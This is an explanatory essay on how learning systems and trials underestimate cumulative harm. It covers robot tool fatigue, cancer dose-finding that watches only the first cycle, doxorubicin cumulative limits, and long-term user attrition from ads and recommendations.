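These results are better evidence than the simulated gear counts for the walking robot Leo, because the learned policies ran on a real robot until parts failed. The gains are also large compared with the variation between trials. For the first tool in the pushing task, the averages differed by 838 uses, with standard deviations of 46 and 88.

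The simulation was better at predicting where a tool would break than how much longer it would last. The broken tools had cracked close to the places with the shortest predicted life. But on the real door, the second tool lasted only 1.6 times as long, not the predicted 6.49. The notches may explain part of the gap, since they concentrate stress and the researchers added them only to the real tools.

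### Why low torque was a poor substitute

Finite element analysis takes a lot of computation, so a simpler measure of wear would be useful. Wu and colleagues trained another set of policies to minimise the torque at the end of the robot's arm. These policies extended the life of three of the four tools. But they did poorly on the second tool, and on the fourth they extended tool life much less than the policy that used stress. In both cases the robot used contacts that needed little torque but concentrated stress inside the tool.

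The stress in a bent bar is proportional to the bending torque and inversely proportional to the square of the bar's thickness. Suppose a robot rewarded for low torque moves its contact so that the torque halves, but the part that bends is only half as thick. The reward increases, but the stress doubles, and with an exponent of 5 the part's life falls to 1/32 of what it was.

A common alternative is to penalise abrupt changes in the commands. *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (2026) does this in a heating and ventilation controller to protect valves and dampers. One version of its penalty adds up the changes |aₜ − aₜ₋₁|, and the other adds up log(1 + |aₜ − aₜ₋₁|). The first version penalises one change of 5 units as much as five changes of 1 unit, while the second penalises it about half as much. If the changes were load cycles on a part with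 a fatigue exponent of 5, the single large change would do 625 times as much damage as the five small ones combined.

The first version may suit a valve that wears in proportion to how far it moves. The second is lenient towards large changes so that the penalty does not dominate the reward during early random exploration. On real hardware, wear is often fastest during that period.

Smoother control can have other benefits that provide little evidence about wear. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) mention wear as a reason for smoothing in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, but their main result on a real drone is that power consumption fell by almost 80%.

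Energy is also a poor measure of wear in batteries. Shi and colleagues cite a type of lithium battery that degrades ten times as much in nearly full cycles as in cycles of 10% depth, for the same amount of energy moved. A fixed cost per unit of energy would be the same for both.

*Fatigue Estimation Methods Comparison for Wind Turbine Control* (Barradas Berglind and Wisniewski, 2014) makes a similar criticism of turbine controllers that minimise an overall measure of stress in the hope of reducing fatigue. At the time, most controllers could use rainflow counting only on a finished record. *Model Predictive Control of Wind Turbines* (2026) describes a newer controller, by Loew and Bottasso, that includes rainflow counting and the stress history in the objective it minimises during operation.

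A proxy for wear can also reflect some of a joint's past loading without counting cycles. In *SATA* (2025), a walking robot's policy receives a running fatigue score for each of its 12 joints and is penalized for loading joints with high scores. This can discourage the robot from overusing one leg, though the score does not estimate how much life a joint has left.

### The damage this reward does not limit

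Wu and colleagues trained each policy for 2,500 simulated episodes. Under the task-only policies, the notched real tools broke after 281 to 844 uses. At that rate, 2,500 real episodes would have broken about three to nine tools, and the clumsier movements of a policy early in training might have broken more. Training in simulation avoids this wear on real tools, and the method then reduces the wear caused by the finished policy.

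A robot could not easily learn this way on real hardware, because calculating a tool's remaining life requires knowing the stress throughout the tool. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that without measurements of this stress, they cannot use remaining life to update a policy while the robot works.

Simulation also can't determine how strong a particular tool is. Maass (2026), in *Nociception as a Control Primitive*, argues that a machine with only one body cannot learn how fast that body wears, because any trial that would reveal the rate also wears the body out. He proposes a signal like pain and a memory of which activities caused it. In his simulation of 2,000 floor layers' knees, the two together extended working life from age 55.2 to 59.6. Without the memory, the gain was only about a year, since the workers went back to harmful tasks when the pain faded. A robot's tool may give no comparable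 signal, because early fatigue damage is hard to detect.

The damage calculation also restarts from zero in every episode. In the pushing task, the policy observes only the positions of the tool, the cylinder and the target, so it uses a nearly broken tool the same way as a new one. This may waste some of the tool's life. Suppose one way of pushing uses up a thousandth of the left side's life per episode, and another does the same to the right side. Either would break the tool after 1,000 episodes, but a robot that alternated between them could continue for 2,000. Wu and colleagues suggest adding a controller that switches between policies according to the estimated wear.

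Their reward doesn't cap damage either. Suppose a job needs 500 pushes. One policy places the cylinder very accurately but breaks the tool after 300, while another is slightly less accurate but its tool lasts for 700. If the extra accuracy adds more reward than the longer tool life, the learner will prefer the first policy, and the tool will break before the job is done. The adaptive bounds don't prevent this, because they compare each tool life with those from recent attempts, not with what the job requires.

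This is a general weakness of putting harm into the reward. *MC-CPO* (2026), a study of tutoring software, notes that a reward penalty lets benefits offset harm, so it does not guarantee that harm stays within a limit. The designer can increase the penalty, but *CSPO* (2026) explains that a smooth penalty, such as the square of the amount over the limit, typically becomes equivalent to a limit only as its weight goes to infinity. Large weights can make learning unstable and the policy too cautious.

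### Sharing wear between joints and choosing when a part fails

*RUL-Aware RRT* (Li, Zeng and Li, 2026) describes a related method, a motion planner for an arm with six joint motors that takes account of how worn each joint already is. The planner looks for a short path, but it also adds a penalty for moving each joint, which rises as the joint's remaining life falls. It updates the remaining lives after every task, so work gradually shifts to the less worn joints.

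All the tests were in simulation. When one joint began with a tenth of its normal life, the arm completed 48 to 57% more tasks before that joint failed. When all six joints began healthy, after 80 tasks the weakest had only about 0.5 to 4% more life left than with an ordinary planner. Balancing wear therefore helps mainly when one joint is already much weaker than the others.

The simulation measured wear by how far each joint had turned, so lifting a heavy load counted the same as moving an empty gripper. The article also reports that the planner increased both the total life used and the total life left, which is impossible if the joints start with the same total. As in the tool study, the method penalizes wear but does not limit it, so the planner can still move a joint close to failure.

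Jha, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Health Aware Control Strategy*, come closer to a lifetime budget. They simulated a motor shaft that wears out after 3.4 seconds at full voltage, and trained a controller to make it last 9 seconds. At each step, the program predicts the shaft's remaining life by assuming the current voltage will continue. This prediction is part of the state, and the reward falls with the square of the gap between the predicted life and the time left until the 9-second target.

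The trained controller used up the shaft's life at about 9 seconds, as intended. It may still miss the target if other parts of the reward outweigh the penalty. The penalty also applies when the shaft would last past the target time, which makes sense only if the shaft has no use after that.

Each training run began with a new simulated shaft, and learning settled after about 1,500 runs. Each run lasted 10 seconds, slightly longer than the target life, so the same training on a real motor could have worn out more than a thousand shafts.

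## Cancer drug trials that watch only the first treatment cycle

Engineers can wear out a simulated motor shaft repeatedly without damaging a real one, but no simulator predicts a new cancer drug's side effects that well, so doctors eventually have to test the drug on people. In a phase I trial, usually the first such test, they look for the highest dose that patients can tolerate. Nobody knows that dose beforehand, so some patients will receive doses that are too high. This is exploration under a safety limit, but the limit covers only the first few weeks of a treatment that may last for months.

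### How doctors search for a dose

Cancer patients usually take drugs in cycles of three or four weeks. A phase I trial starts with a small group, often three patients, at a low dose. Doctors watch them for one cycle and count the dose-limiting toxicities, which are mostly side effects of grade 3 (severe) or higher on a standard scale. If there are few enough, the next group gets a higher dose.

Under the simplest rule, 3+3, the dose goes up if none of three patients has a dose-limiting toxicity. If one does, three more patients get the same dose, and if two or more do, the dose is too high. Other methods fit a curve of risk against dose and aim for a target risk. *Dose finding studies for therapies with late‐onset toxicities* (Barnett, Boix and colleagues, 2022) puts the usual target at 20 to 30% of patients, and some designs allow up to 33%. The highest acceptable dose is the maximum tolerated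 dose, which later trials use.

This is a per-episode limit in which the episode is a treatment cycle, but it applies only to the first cycle. Patients who do well stay on the drug, and if side effects appear later, their doctors treat the side effects, lower the dose or stop the drug. But according to *Redefining Dose-Limiting Toxicity* (Postel-Vinay, 2015), these later side effects often have no influence on the dose that the trial recommends.

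Watching only the first cycle suited older chemotherapy, which patients took for a limited time and which caused much of its severe harm early. Many newer drugs target particular molecules that a tumour depends on. Patients take them until the cancer becomes resistant or the side effects become intolerable, so the number of cycles is unknown at the start.

### From one cycle to six

Suppose 25% of patients have a severe side effect in the first cycle at a drug's maximum tolerated dose, a rate within the usual target. Over a longer course of treatment, the share harmed will be higher.

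The total rises even if nothing builds up in the body, because each cycle is another chance of harm. If the risk is p in every cycle, the chance of at least one severe side effect in K cycles is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

With p = 0.25 and K = 6, this gives a total risk of 82%. If the total over six cycles were only 50%, the risk per cycle must have fallen after the first. Of the 75% of patients who got through the first cycle unharmed, two thirds (50/75) would also have got through the next five, which is an average risk of about 8% per cycle, roughly a third of the risk in the first.

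These totals assume that every patient completes all six cycles, but many stop early. In *Delayed adverse events in phase I trials* (2018), Welsh, Spicer and Sarker found that only 8 of 60 patients on targeted drugs at a London hospital completed six cycles.

### Repeated risk and accumulating damage

Late side effects are easily mistaken for accumulating damage. For *Phase I trials of molecularly targeted agents* (2011), doctors at two cancer hospitals, one in London and one near Paris, reviewed 36 trials with 445 patients. They found no cumulative toxicity, even though 33 of the 57 severe side effects they recorded came after the first cycle, as did the worst side effect for half of the patients.

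Most of the severe side effects came after the first cycle, even though they were less frequent per cycle by then, because there were far more later cycles. The patients went through 445 first cycles and 1,121 later ones, with 5.4 severe side effects per 100 first cycles and 2.9 per 100 later ones.

If the risk is the same in every cycle, researchers can calculate the total risk from the first. If damage accumulates, they may learn almost nothing from the first cycle, because early cycles look safe at doses that will eventually do serious harm. Reactions can also be delayed. *Design considerations for early-phase clinical trials of immune-oncology agents* reports that in 576 patients taking the immune drug nivolumab, the median time until side effects appeared ranged from 5 weeks for the skin to 15 weeks for the kidneys. The usual observation window in early trials of such drugs was 28 days.

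The risk of a severe side effect can fall from one cycle to the next even while damage accumulates, because the patients most sensitive to the drug tend to leave the trial first. Suppose 30% of patients are sensitive to a drug and have a 70% risk in every cycle. The others have a 5% risk in the first cycle and, because damage is building up, an 8% risk in the second. Anyone who has a severe side effect leaves the trial. The overall risk then falls from 24.5% in the first cycle to 15.4% in the second, even though the drug has become more dangerous for the less sensitive patients.

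The 2011 review is also weak evidence about slow damage. Half of its patients were treated for 55 days or less, so a harm that takes a year to develop would hardly have shown up.

*Towards new methods for the determination of dose limiting toxicities*, a larger 2014 analysis of 54 trials by Postel-Vinay, Collette and colleagues, also found many late side effects, with 936 severe ones in the first cycle and 1,087 in the next five. Late side effects are not limited to targeted drugs. Among Welsh and colleagues' patients on combinations that included older chemotherapy, 14 of the 24 who had a grade 3 side effect had their first one after cycle 1.

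The drugs may not have caused some of these events. Cancer World's *Redefining the primary objective of phase I oncology trials* argues that people with advanced cancer often have fatigue and abnormal liver tests with or without treatment. This problem probably gets worse in later cycles, as the disease progresses, so the counts may overstate late harm from the drugs.

### Moderate harm that lasts

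The severity threshold also hides the harm from milder side effects that persist. Postel-Vinay gives the example of moderate diarrhoea, which a patient may put up with for a week but not for months. Because it never reaches grade 3, it does not usually count against the dose.

In the 54 trials, 15% of patients received less than three quarters of their intended dose in the first cycle, but only 9.1% of those patients had a side effect that their trial defined as dose-limiting. Some patients may have missed doses for reasons other than side effects. Even so, a dose that many patients can't keep taking can pass the safety test. After a phase I trial of the lung cancer drug ceritinib, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a dose of 750 mg a day, but its reviewers were worried about stomach and bowel side effects and asked for studies of lower doses taken with a meal.

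### A lifetime limit for doxorubicin

Doxorubicin, an older chemotherapy drug, injures the heart muscle, and the damage clearly accumulates. *Cardiovascular Toxicities from Systemic Breast Cancer Therapy* describes the chronic form of this injury as progressive and irreversible. It typically appears within a year of treatment but can take ten years or more. Because the damage accumulates, oncologists add up all the doxorubicin a patient has ever received, in milligrams per square metre of body surface (mg/m²).

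The table gives three sets of estimates of heart risk. The first comes from an early study cited in *High cumulative doxorubicin dose for advanced soft tissue sarcoma*, the second from a retrospective study cited in *Mitochondrial-Targeted Therapy for Doxorubicin-Induced Cardiotoxicity*, and the third from the US label, Pfizer's *doxorubicin hydrochloride*. The studies mainly counted heart failure, while the label covers heart muscle disease more broadly.

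| Total dose (mg/m²) | Early study | Retrospective study | US label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | – | – | 1–2% |
| 400 | 3% | 5% | 3–5% |
| 450 | – | – | 5–8% |
| 500 | – | 16% | 6–20% |
| 550 | 7% | 26% | – |
| 700 | 18% | 48% | – |

The usual recommended lifetime maximum for doxorubicin is now 400 to 450 mg/m². Doctors once commonly used a limit of 550 mg/m², because heart failure became much more frequent beyond that point, according to *Anticancer Chemotherapy and it's Anaesthetic Implications (Current Concepts)*. According to the label, doctors should also count earlier doses of related drugs, so a patient may begin a first course of doxorubicin with part of the limit already used up.

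A first-cycle test would not have revealed the problem. At 75 mg/m² per cycle, for example, one cycle uses a sixth of a 450 mg/m² budget. Even after four cycles, the risk listed on the label is only 1 to 2%, which a trial with a few dozen patients could easily miss. Watching all six cycles might not be enough either, because the damage can appear years after treatment ends.

Risk rises more steeply as the total dose grows. In the retrospective study, the first 400 mg/m² carried a risk of 5%, an average of 1.25 percentage points per 100 mg/m². The next 100 mg/m² added 11 points, about nine times that average. A lifetime budget still works, because doctors only need to know the total at which the risk becomes unacceptable. A fixed penalty per milligram would be too high for the early doses or too low for the late ones.

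The cumulative dose limit is still only a rough guide to how much any one patient's heart can tolerate. *Cell death regulation in myocardial toxicity induced by antineoplastic drugs* cites slight changes in the hearts of some childhood cancer survivors after only 100 mg/m², while about half of the patients in the retrospective study would have tolerated 700 mg/m² without heart failure. The limit is therefore too high for some patients and ends useful treatment too soon for others. Postel-Vinay notes that doctors often stop conventional chemotherapy for safety reasons while the tumour is still responding.

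Setting the limit also required evidence from people who had already been harmed. According to *Inter-Individual Variation and Cardioprotection in Anthracycline-Induced Heart Failure*, doctors first saw this kind of heart failure in trials in the 1960s, but Von Hoff and colleagues did not show until 1979 that its probability depended on the total dose. For a new drug, there is no curve relating total dose to the probability of harm.

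### Limiting each cycle or the whole course

Widmer, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *TITE-CLRM*, compared limiting the risk of toxicity in single cycles with limiting it over a whole course of treatment. They simulated a drug that patients take for three six-week cycles, running 1,000 trials for each method and pattern of risk. All the methods ruled out a dose if there was at least a 25% probability that its risk of a dose-limiting toxicity exceeded 33%, but they measured that risk over different periods.

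The table shows how often each method picked a suitable dose when no patients dropped out. A dose was suitable if its total risk over the three cycles was 16 to 33%.

| Period covered by the 33% limit | Constant risk | Rising risk | Falling risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cycle only | 20% | 1% | 50% |
| Each cycle separately | 12% | 4% | 21% |
| Whole course, waiting for all three cycles | 87% | 87% | 87% |
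| Whole course, using partial results | 89% | 84% | 92% |

(The article's text describes the 21% as the chance of picking too high a dose, but its chart shows it as the chance of picking a suitable one.)

When the two single-cycle methods were wrong, they nearly always chose too high a dose. Watching every cycle did not help much, because each cycle was allowed a 33% risk of its own, so the total risk over three cycles could reach 1 − 0.67³, or 70%.

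The comparison is somewhat unfair, since Widmer and colleagues judged the single-cycle limits by a total that those limits were not designed to control. A limit of 12.5% per cycle would keep the total at 33% if the risk were constant, but it would rule out good doses of a drug whose risk is concentrated in the first cycle. If the risk rises in later cycles, a first-cycle test can't detect the increase, however strict the limit. For a drug that patients take until it stops working, nobody knows how many cycles the 33% has to cover.

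### Using patients who are still in treatment

Trials use the short window mainly to save time. Suppose a trial needs ten groups of patients, one after another, and a cycle lasts four weeks. The trial takes 40 weeks if each group must complete one cycle before the next can start, but 240 weeks, or more than four and a half years, if each must complete six. In Widmer and colleagues' simulations, the method that waited for all three cycles took over eight years in extreme cases when 55% of patients dropped out.

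The time-to-event continual reassessment method, or TITE-CRM, avoids most of the delay by giving partial weight to patients who are still under observation. Cheung and Chappell proposed it in 2000. Barnett and colleagues write the model as

G = w·F(d), with w = u/S

F(d) is the estimated risk at dose d over the full observation period of S cycles, and u is the number of cycles the patient has completed. G is the model's estimate of the risk during the part of treatment already observed. If a patient has a dose-limiting toxicity, w becomes 1 immediately.

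For example, suppose the full period is three cycles and the current estimate of F, the risk of harm over that period, is 0.39. A patient who has completed one cycle has a weight of 1/3, so the estimated risk up to that point is 13%. If the patient is unharmed, that is only weak evidence that the dose is safe, because 87% of patients would be unharmed after one cycle even if the estimate were right. Only 61% would get through all three cycles unharmed, so a patient who does lowers the estimated risk more. After each update, the next group gets the dose whose estimated risk is closest to the target.

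With this method, the ten groups could start four weeks apart. The last group would start in week 36 and finish six cycles in week 60, so the trial would take 20 weeks longer than one that watched only the first cycle. Widmer and colleagues' own method for using partial results, which models the risk in each cycle, was the fastest of the four they tested. With constant risk and no dropout, it needed about 16 patients on average, compared with 23 for the first-cycle method.

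The simple weights in TITE-CRM assume that risk is spread evenly over time. If accumulated damage causes harm only in the third cycle, a patient who has safely completed one cycle still counts a third as much as one who has safely completed all three. By the time the first group reaches its third cycle, two more groups have started, perhaps at higher doses. A better weight for such a drug would start low and rise towards the end, but choosing it requires knowing how the damage accumulates.

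Barnett and colleagues compared eight methods that take late side effects into account, and a version of TITE-CRM that uses the actual doses was one of the two best overall. When every available dose was unsafe, it stopped 73% of simulated trials for safety but still recommended an unsafe dose in the other 27%. The simulations also provide little evidence about accumulating damage. Barnett and colleagues describe their risk pattern as "reflective of cumulative toxicity", but the risk in each cycle was a third of the risk in the previous cycle.

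### What guidance asks for and what trials report

The FDA began Project Optimus, a reform of cancer drug dosing, in 2021 and issued guidance for companies in 2024. In the guidance, the agency asks companies to consider late side effects, milder ones that persist, and how often patients interrupt, reduce or stop treatment. It also encourages them to compare two or more doses, preferably in a randomised trial, instead of proceeding directly with the highest tolerable dose. Riviere, Andrillon and colleagues (2026) still use this guidance as their standard in *Evaluating Early‐Stage Oncology Clinical Trial Designs in the Era of Project Optimus*.

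In Europe, the researchers behind the 54-trial study recommended in 2014 that the final choice of dose should use information from every cycle. Postel-Vinay explains that they still kept the first-cycle window for deciding when to raise the dose, to keep trials affordable and avoid making patients wait longer for effective drugs. In a survey of 65 phase I investigators that she cites, four out of five wanted a longer window, as long as it did not delay enrolment.

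Side effects that appear after the first treatment cycle can still lower the recommended dose. This protects future patients better than those in the trial, because other groups may have received higher doses by the time the side effects appear.

Riviere and colleagues found 491 papers proposing new trial designs, more than 100 of which deal with late side effects. But in a review of trial plans from 2021 to 2024, 40% used 3+3 and 32% used BOIN, a newer method that compares the observed share of harmed patients with preset bounds. In their standard forms, neither method gives partial weight to patients still under observation.

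Published trial results often leave out side effects that appear after the first cycle. In *Reporting and impact of subsequent cycle toxicities in oncology*, Rami, DuBois and Campbell (2024) examined 489 reports of phase I trials published in one leading journal between 2000 and 2020. Of these, 86% gave the dose-limiting toxicities of the first cycle, but only 9.6% gave those of later cycles, and more recent reports were less likely to include the later ones. In the trials that did report them, a median of 14.8% of patients had a dose-limiting toxicity after the first cycle. That figure may be too high for trials in general, because researchers who saw many late side effects may have been more likely to report them.

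### Bandit algorithms

Choosing doses for one patient after another resembles the multi-armed bandit, a standard reinforcement learning problem in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown payoffs. In a drug trial, each dose is an option. Riviere and colleagues cite three papers on bandit designs for dose-finding and three on other reinforcement learning designs, within a mixed category that makes up 4.9% of new proposals.

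A bandit algorithm learns only from the outcomes its designers give it. If those are first-cycle side effects, it will miss the same late harm that the 3+3 design misses. If they cover six cycles, each result arrives months after the choice of dose, and the algorithm needs a way to learn from unfinished treatments. In the basic bandit model, using an option does not change it, but a patient's sixth dose of doxorubicin is more dangerous to the heart than the first.

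## Users who lose trust and leave

Online services also explore. A music app may test how many advertisements its listeners will tolerate, and a recommendation system may suggest an unfamiliar kind of article to see whether a reader likes it. One such trial annoys the user for a few seconds at most. But people do give up on services, and attrition, the permanent loss of users, also means the service stops getting data from them. The best measurements come from advertising, because a company can count advertisements exactly and randomly vary how many each person hears.

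### Twenty-one months of extra advertisements

*Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on almost 35 million listeners of Pandora, an internet radio service. The experiment ran for 21 months, from June 2014 to April 2016. Pandora assigned 1% of its listeners to each of nine groups and 10% to a control group, and kept everyone in the same group throughout. Each of the nine groups had a different combination of ad breaks per hour (three, four or six) and average ads per break (1, 1.5 or 2). The control group had the usual four breaks an hour, which alternated between one ad and two.

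The actual differences were smaller than planned, because Pandora could not always sell every slot and changed the ads only in its mobile apps. The lightest group heard 2.7 ads an hour, the control group 3.6 and the heaviest group 5.0.

At first the groups listened almost equally. The gap then widened for a year and levelled off only after 12 to 15 months. In the final month, the group that heard the most ads listened for 2.9% fewer hours than the control group, and the group that heard the fewest listened for 1.8% more. Across all the groups, each additional ad per hour reduced listening by about 2.1%. The researchers also repeated their analysis for every month as if the experiment had ended there, and found that a test of one or two months could have underestimated the final effect by a factor of three. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a later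 Pandora experiment with over seven million users, in which the effect on listening again took more than a year to settle.

Limiting the number of ads per break would not have prevented this harm. The group with the heaviest ad load never heard more than two ads in a row, and ordinary listeners also heard two in every other break. Monitoring individual sessions would not have helped much either, because people hardly shortened them. Only 18% of the lost hours came from people listening less on the days they used Pandora, while 42% came from people using it on fewer days and 40% from people who stopped using it altogether.

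Even the departures caused by the extra ads were hard to detect. Only about 41% of the listeners in the study were still active in the final month, and most of the others had left for reasons that had little to do with the experiment. Each extra ad per hour raised the share who left by 0.34 percentage points. In the heaviest group, with 1.8 million people, that comes to about 8,500 additional departures. Nobody could identify those listeners, because the effect of the extra ads appears only in a comparison between large random groups.

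Ordinary usage records are a poor substitute for such a comparison. People who listen for many hours a day use up the ads available to them, so they hear fewer ads per hour. Fewer ads then appear to cause more listening, even though the heavy listening is partly what reduced the ads. Goli and colleagues found that one standard analysis of these records overstated the loss of listening hours by a factor of three.

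### Telling a changed user from a changed page

Google faced a related problem with the ads beside its search results. If it shows more ads, people may gradually learn to ignore them, which its researchers call ads blindness. But the number of clicks also changes immediately because the page is different, and this immediate effect is usually much larger and varies with the season and other updates. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) describe two ways to separate the lasting change in users from the immediate effect in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*.

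The first is to add a period after the experiment in which both groups see the same page. Suppose one group has seen extra ads for three months and the other has seen the usual number. Once both see the usual number, any remaining difference in their clicks must come from what they experienced before. The disadvantage is that the result arrives only after the experiment is over.

The second method follows the change as it happens. Besides the group that sees extra ads for months, Google picks a new random group every day and shows it extra ads for that day only. On any given day, both groups see the same page, but the daily group has seen the usual page on nearly every earlier day. If the daily group clicks more than the long-term group, the difference is due to the long exposure.

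Hohnhold and colleagues used this method on ten changes to the ad system. Users' willingness to click gradually rose or fell towards a new level, depending on the quality of the ads they had seen. Unlike a cracked gear, a user's attitude can improve. The researchers found especially strong effects on smartphones, where Google cut the number of ads by about half over two years. They say this was good for both users and the business, but give no figures.

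Ads blindness is a narrower harm than attrition. Users who ignore ads cost Google money but may lose little themselves. Those who have stopped using Google generate no clicks to measure.

### What a short test misses

The changes in Google's users roughly followed a curve of the form

effect after t months = E·(1 − e^(−t/τ))

where E is the final effect and τ sets how slowly it develops. Suppose the loss of listening on Pandora followed such a curve with τ = 4.5 months, so that it reached 95% of its final size after thirteen and a half months. A two-month test would then see 36% of the loss, in line with what the researchers found, and a two-week test would see only 10%.

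The income from extra ads arrives immediately. A program that adjusted the ad load every two weeks to maximise measured profit would therefore count all of the gain but only a tenth of the loss, and would play too many ads. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) warn more generally in *Focus on the Long-Term* that a short-term effect does not always predict the effect after users have adapted.

A longer test measures the harm more accurately, but it has to cause the harm to do so. Pandora had to play extra ads to the same people for over a year to learn how many would leave. Doctors faced the same problem with the cancer drug doxorubicin, because they had to set its lifetime dose limit using data from patients it had harmed.

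### A model in which disappointed users leave

In a standard bandit problem, the learner's choices affect its reward but not the horizon, which is how long the interaction lasts. *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) presents a model in which the system's policy also affects the horizon, because users can leave. When a user arrives, the system recommends an item from one of several categories. If the user clicks, the system earns a reward of 1 and makes another recommendation. If the user doesn't click, the system earns nothing and the user may leave for good. The system tries again if the user stays and moves on to the next user otherwise.

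Suppose first that all users are alike. They click on a category with probability p, and after not clicking they leave with probability q. The chance of losing the user in any round is q(1 − p), so the relationship lasts 1/(q(1 − p)) rounds on average and brings in

p / (q(1 − p))

clicks. Imagine a category of sensational articles with p = 0.6, where half of those who don't click leave in disgust. It earns 0.6/(0.5 × 0.4) = 3 clicks per user. A duller category with p = 0.5 and q = 0.1 earns 0.5/(0.1 × 0.5) = 10. A system that simply picked the category with more clicks per recommendation would choose the wrong one.

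### Two kinds of reader

If all users are of one type, the best policy is to recommend the same category every time, but with two types this can be a mistake because each click gives information about which type the user is.

On a hypothetical news site, 10% of readers are enthusiasts and 90% are casual readers. Enthusiasts click on a specialist article 95% of the time and on a general one 90% of the time. For casual readers, the figures are 5% and 50%. Everyone leaves after the first article they don't click on. The table gives the expected number of clicks per reader, calculated with a formula that Ben-Porat and colleagues derive.

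| Policy | Enthusiast | Casual reader | Average reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always specialist | 19.0 | 0.05 | 1.95 |
| Always general | 9.0 | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| Three general, then specialist | 16.3 | 0.88 | 2.42 |

The third policy is the best possible one in this example and earns 24% more than the better of the fixed policies. It works because casual readers are more likely to leave early. A reader who has clicked on three general articles has a 39% chance of being an enthusiast, compared with 10% at the start. Switching to specialist articles is then worthwhile, even though a casual reader who has stayed this long will almost certainly leave at the next one.

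In Ben-Porat and colleagues' example, the gain over the better fixed policy is only about 0.00001 clicks per user. This is enough to prove their point in theory, since any constant shortfall per user adds up without limit, but it also shows that a fixed choice can be nearly harmless.

The example assumes the click probabilities are known, but a real site has to estimate them. Ben-Porat and colleagues treat each complete policy, such as "three general, then specialist", as one option to try on a user. They prove that only a few of these policies need testing, and that regret over T users grows no faster than about √T·ln T. Ignoring constants, this bound is 0.09 lost clicks per user for 10,000 users and 0.014 for a million. With a single user type and K categories, the main term of the bound is √(K·T·log T).

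The two-type result applies only when there are two categories and users leave after the first article they don't click on. Learning with more categories, or with users who sometimes stay, is an open problem. Regret also measures lost clicks, not how many users leave. Another user always arrives in the model, so a departure matters only for the clicks that person would have made.

The model also leaves out cumulative wear, so a reader is as likely to leave after the first disappointment as after the fiftieth. Pandora's slowly growing loss could come from a constant risk of leaving, from listeners gradually losing patience, or from listeners taking months to notice the change.

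Two related papers consider a system that knows what each type of user likes but not which type it is serving. *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (2025) shows that, for a broad class of cases, the best policy stops experimenting on a user after a finite number of recommendations. *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences* (2025) likewise proves that the best policy eventually recommends whatever looks best at the moment. The result assumes users' tastes stay the same.

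### When a rival is one click away

Exploration hurts a firm more when disappointed users can go elsewhere. *Competing Bandits* (Aridor, Mansour and colleagues, 2020) studies two firms that face the same bandit problem. Users arrive one at a time and choose a firm, and each firm learns only from its own users.

If every user picks the firm that currently looks better, even slightly, a firm that explores risks losing them all. For example, if its experiments lower the share of satisfied users from 60% to 58% while its rival stays at 60%, each new user picks the rival. The exploring firm then no longer gets the data that would have made its experiments worthwhile, so it falls further behind. Aridor and colleagues call this a "death spiral". In their theoretical model, each firm's best strategy when users choose this way is never to explore on purpose.

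This spares users some bad recommendations today but leaves them worse off overall, because neither firm finds the better options. When a small share of users choose at random, both firms keep receiving data, and a sufficiently better learning algorithm wins the remaining users after an initial phase. A firm that enters the market first can also explore more.

These results come from simple models and simulations, and in some simulations a firm did better by exploring even under strong competition. Still, the results suggest that a monopoly's low attrition is weak evidence that its experiments are harmless, since its users may have no alternative.

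### People who stay without trusting

Attrition is an imperfect measure of lost trust. People may keep using a program they distrust because their employer requires it, or an unreliable service because it is still useful. The ethnographic study *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) found that AI chatbots did not have to perform reliably for people to keep using them. Participants mostly weighed what a chatbot helped them do against the consequences of a mistake, rather than deciding whether to trust it.

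Users can also leave a service's free version by paying to escape annoying ads, which can look like success because it adds revenue. On Pandora, each extra ad per hour led about 3.4 in every 1,000 listeners to leave, and another 1.4 were paying for the ad-free version at the end of the experiment.

People can lose trust only if they notice that something is wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students answered questions about science and logic and then discussed five of them with an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which is no longer available. For the first four questions, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the first experiment, students learned the correct answer after each conversation.

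With this feedback, the always-wrong assistant became less persuasive. When it disagreed with a student, it persuaded the student 56% of the time on the first question and 35% on the fourth. On the fifth question, after four errors in a row, the rate rose to 61%, probably because the researchers had picked a question on which the student felt unsure. An assistant with a perfect record persuaded students 95% of the time.

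Without feedback, the assistant's record made no difference to how often it persuaded people. A consistently wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time, and a consistently right one did no better, at 38%. An operator that watches for departing users would therefore detect the least harm where users are least able to check the answers, and people often ask an assistant because they can't check the answers themselves.

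### How trust falls and recovers

When people notice errors, their trust usually falls quickly. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* lists three patterns from earlier research: trust at one moment depends strongly on trust just before it, failures lower trust more than successes raise it, and trust tends to stabilise as people get used to a system.

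Because a failure lowers trust more than a success raises it, a little more exploration can make trust fall when it had been growing. Suppose each failure lowers trust by five points and each success raises it by one. Trust then falls on average if more than one in six recommendations (16.7%) fail. Suppose also that a service's usual recommendations fail 12% of the time and its experimental ones fail 60% of the time. If 5% of its recommendations are experimental, the overall failure rate is 14.4% and trust still grows. Raising that share to 10% brings the failure rate to 16.8%, and trust begins to fall.

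Several recent experiments have examined whether lost trust returns. Han and Ko (2025), in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, gave 294 South Koreans three rounds of simulated investment advice, and some received wrong advice in the second round. Their trust dropped sharply but recovered by the third round. On a seven-point scale, it went from 4.50 in the first round to 4.75 in the third for people who received an explanation of the error, and from 4.55 to 4.73 for those who did not. Trust also rose from 4.60 to 4.88 among people who saw no error, so part of the recovery probably came from familiarity with the task.

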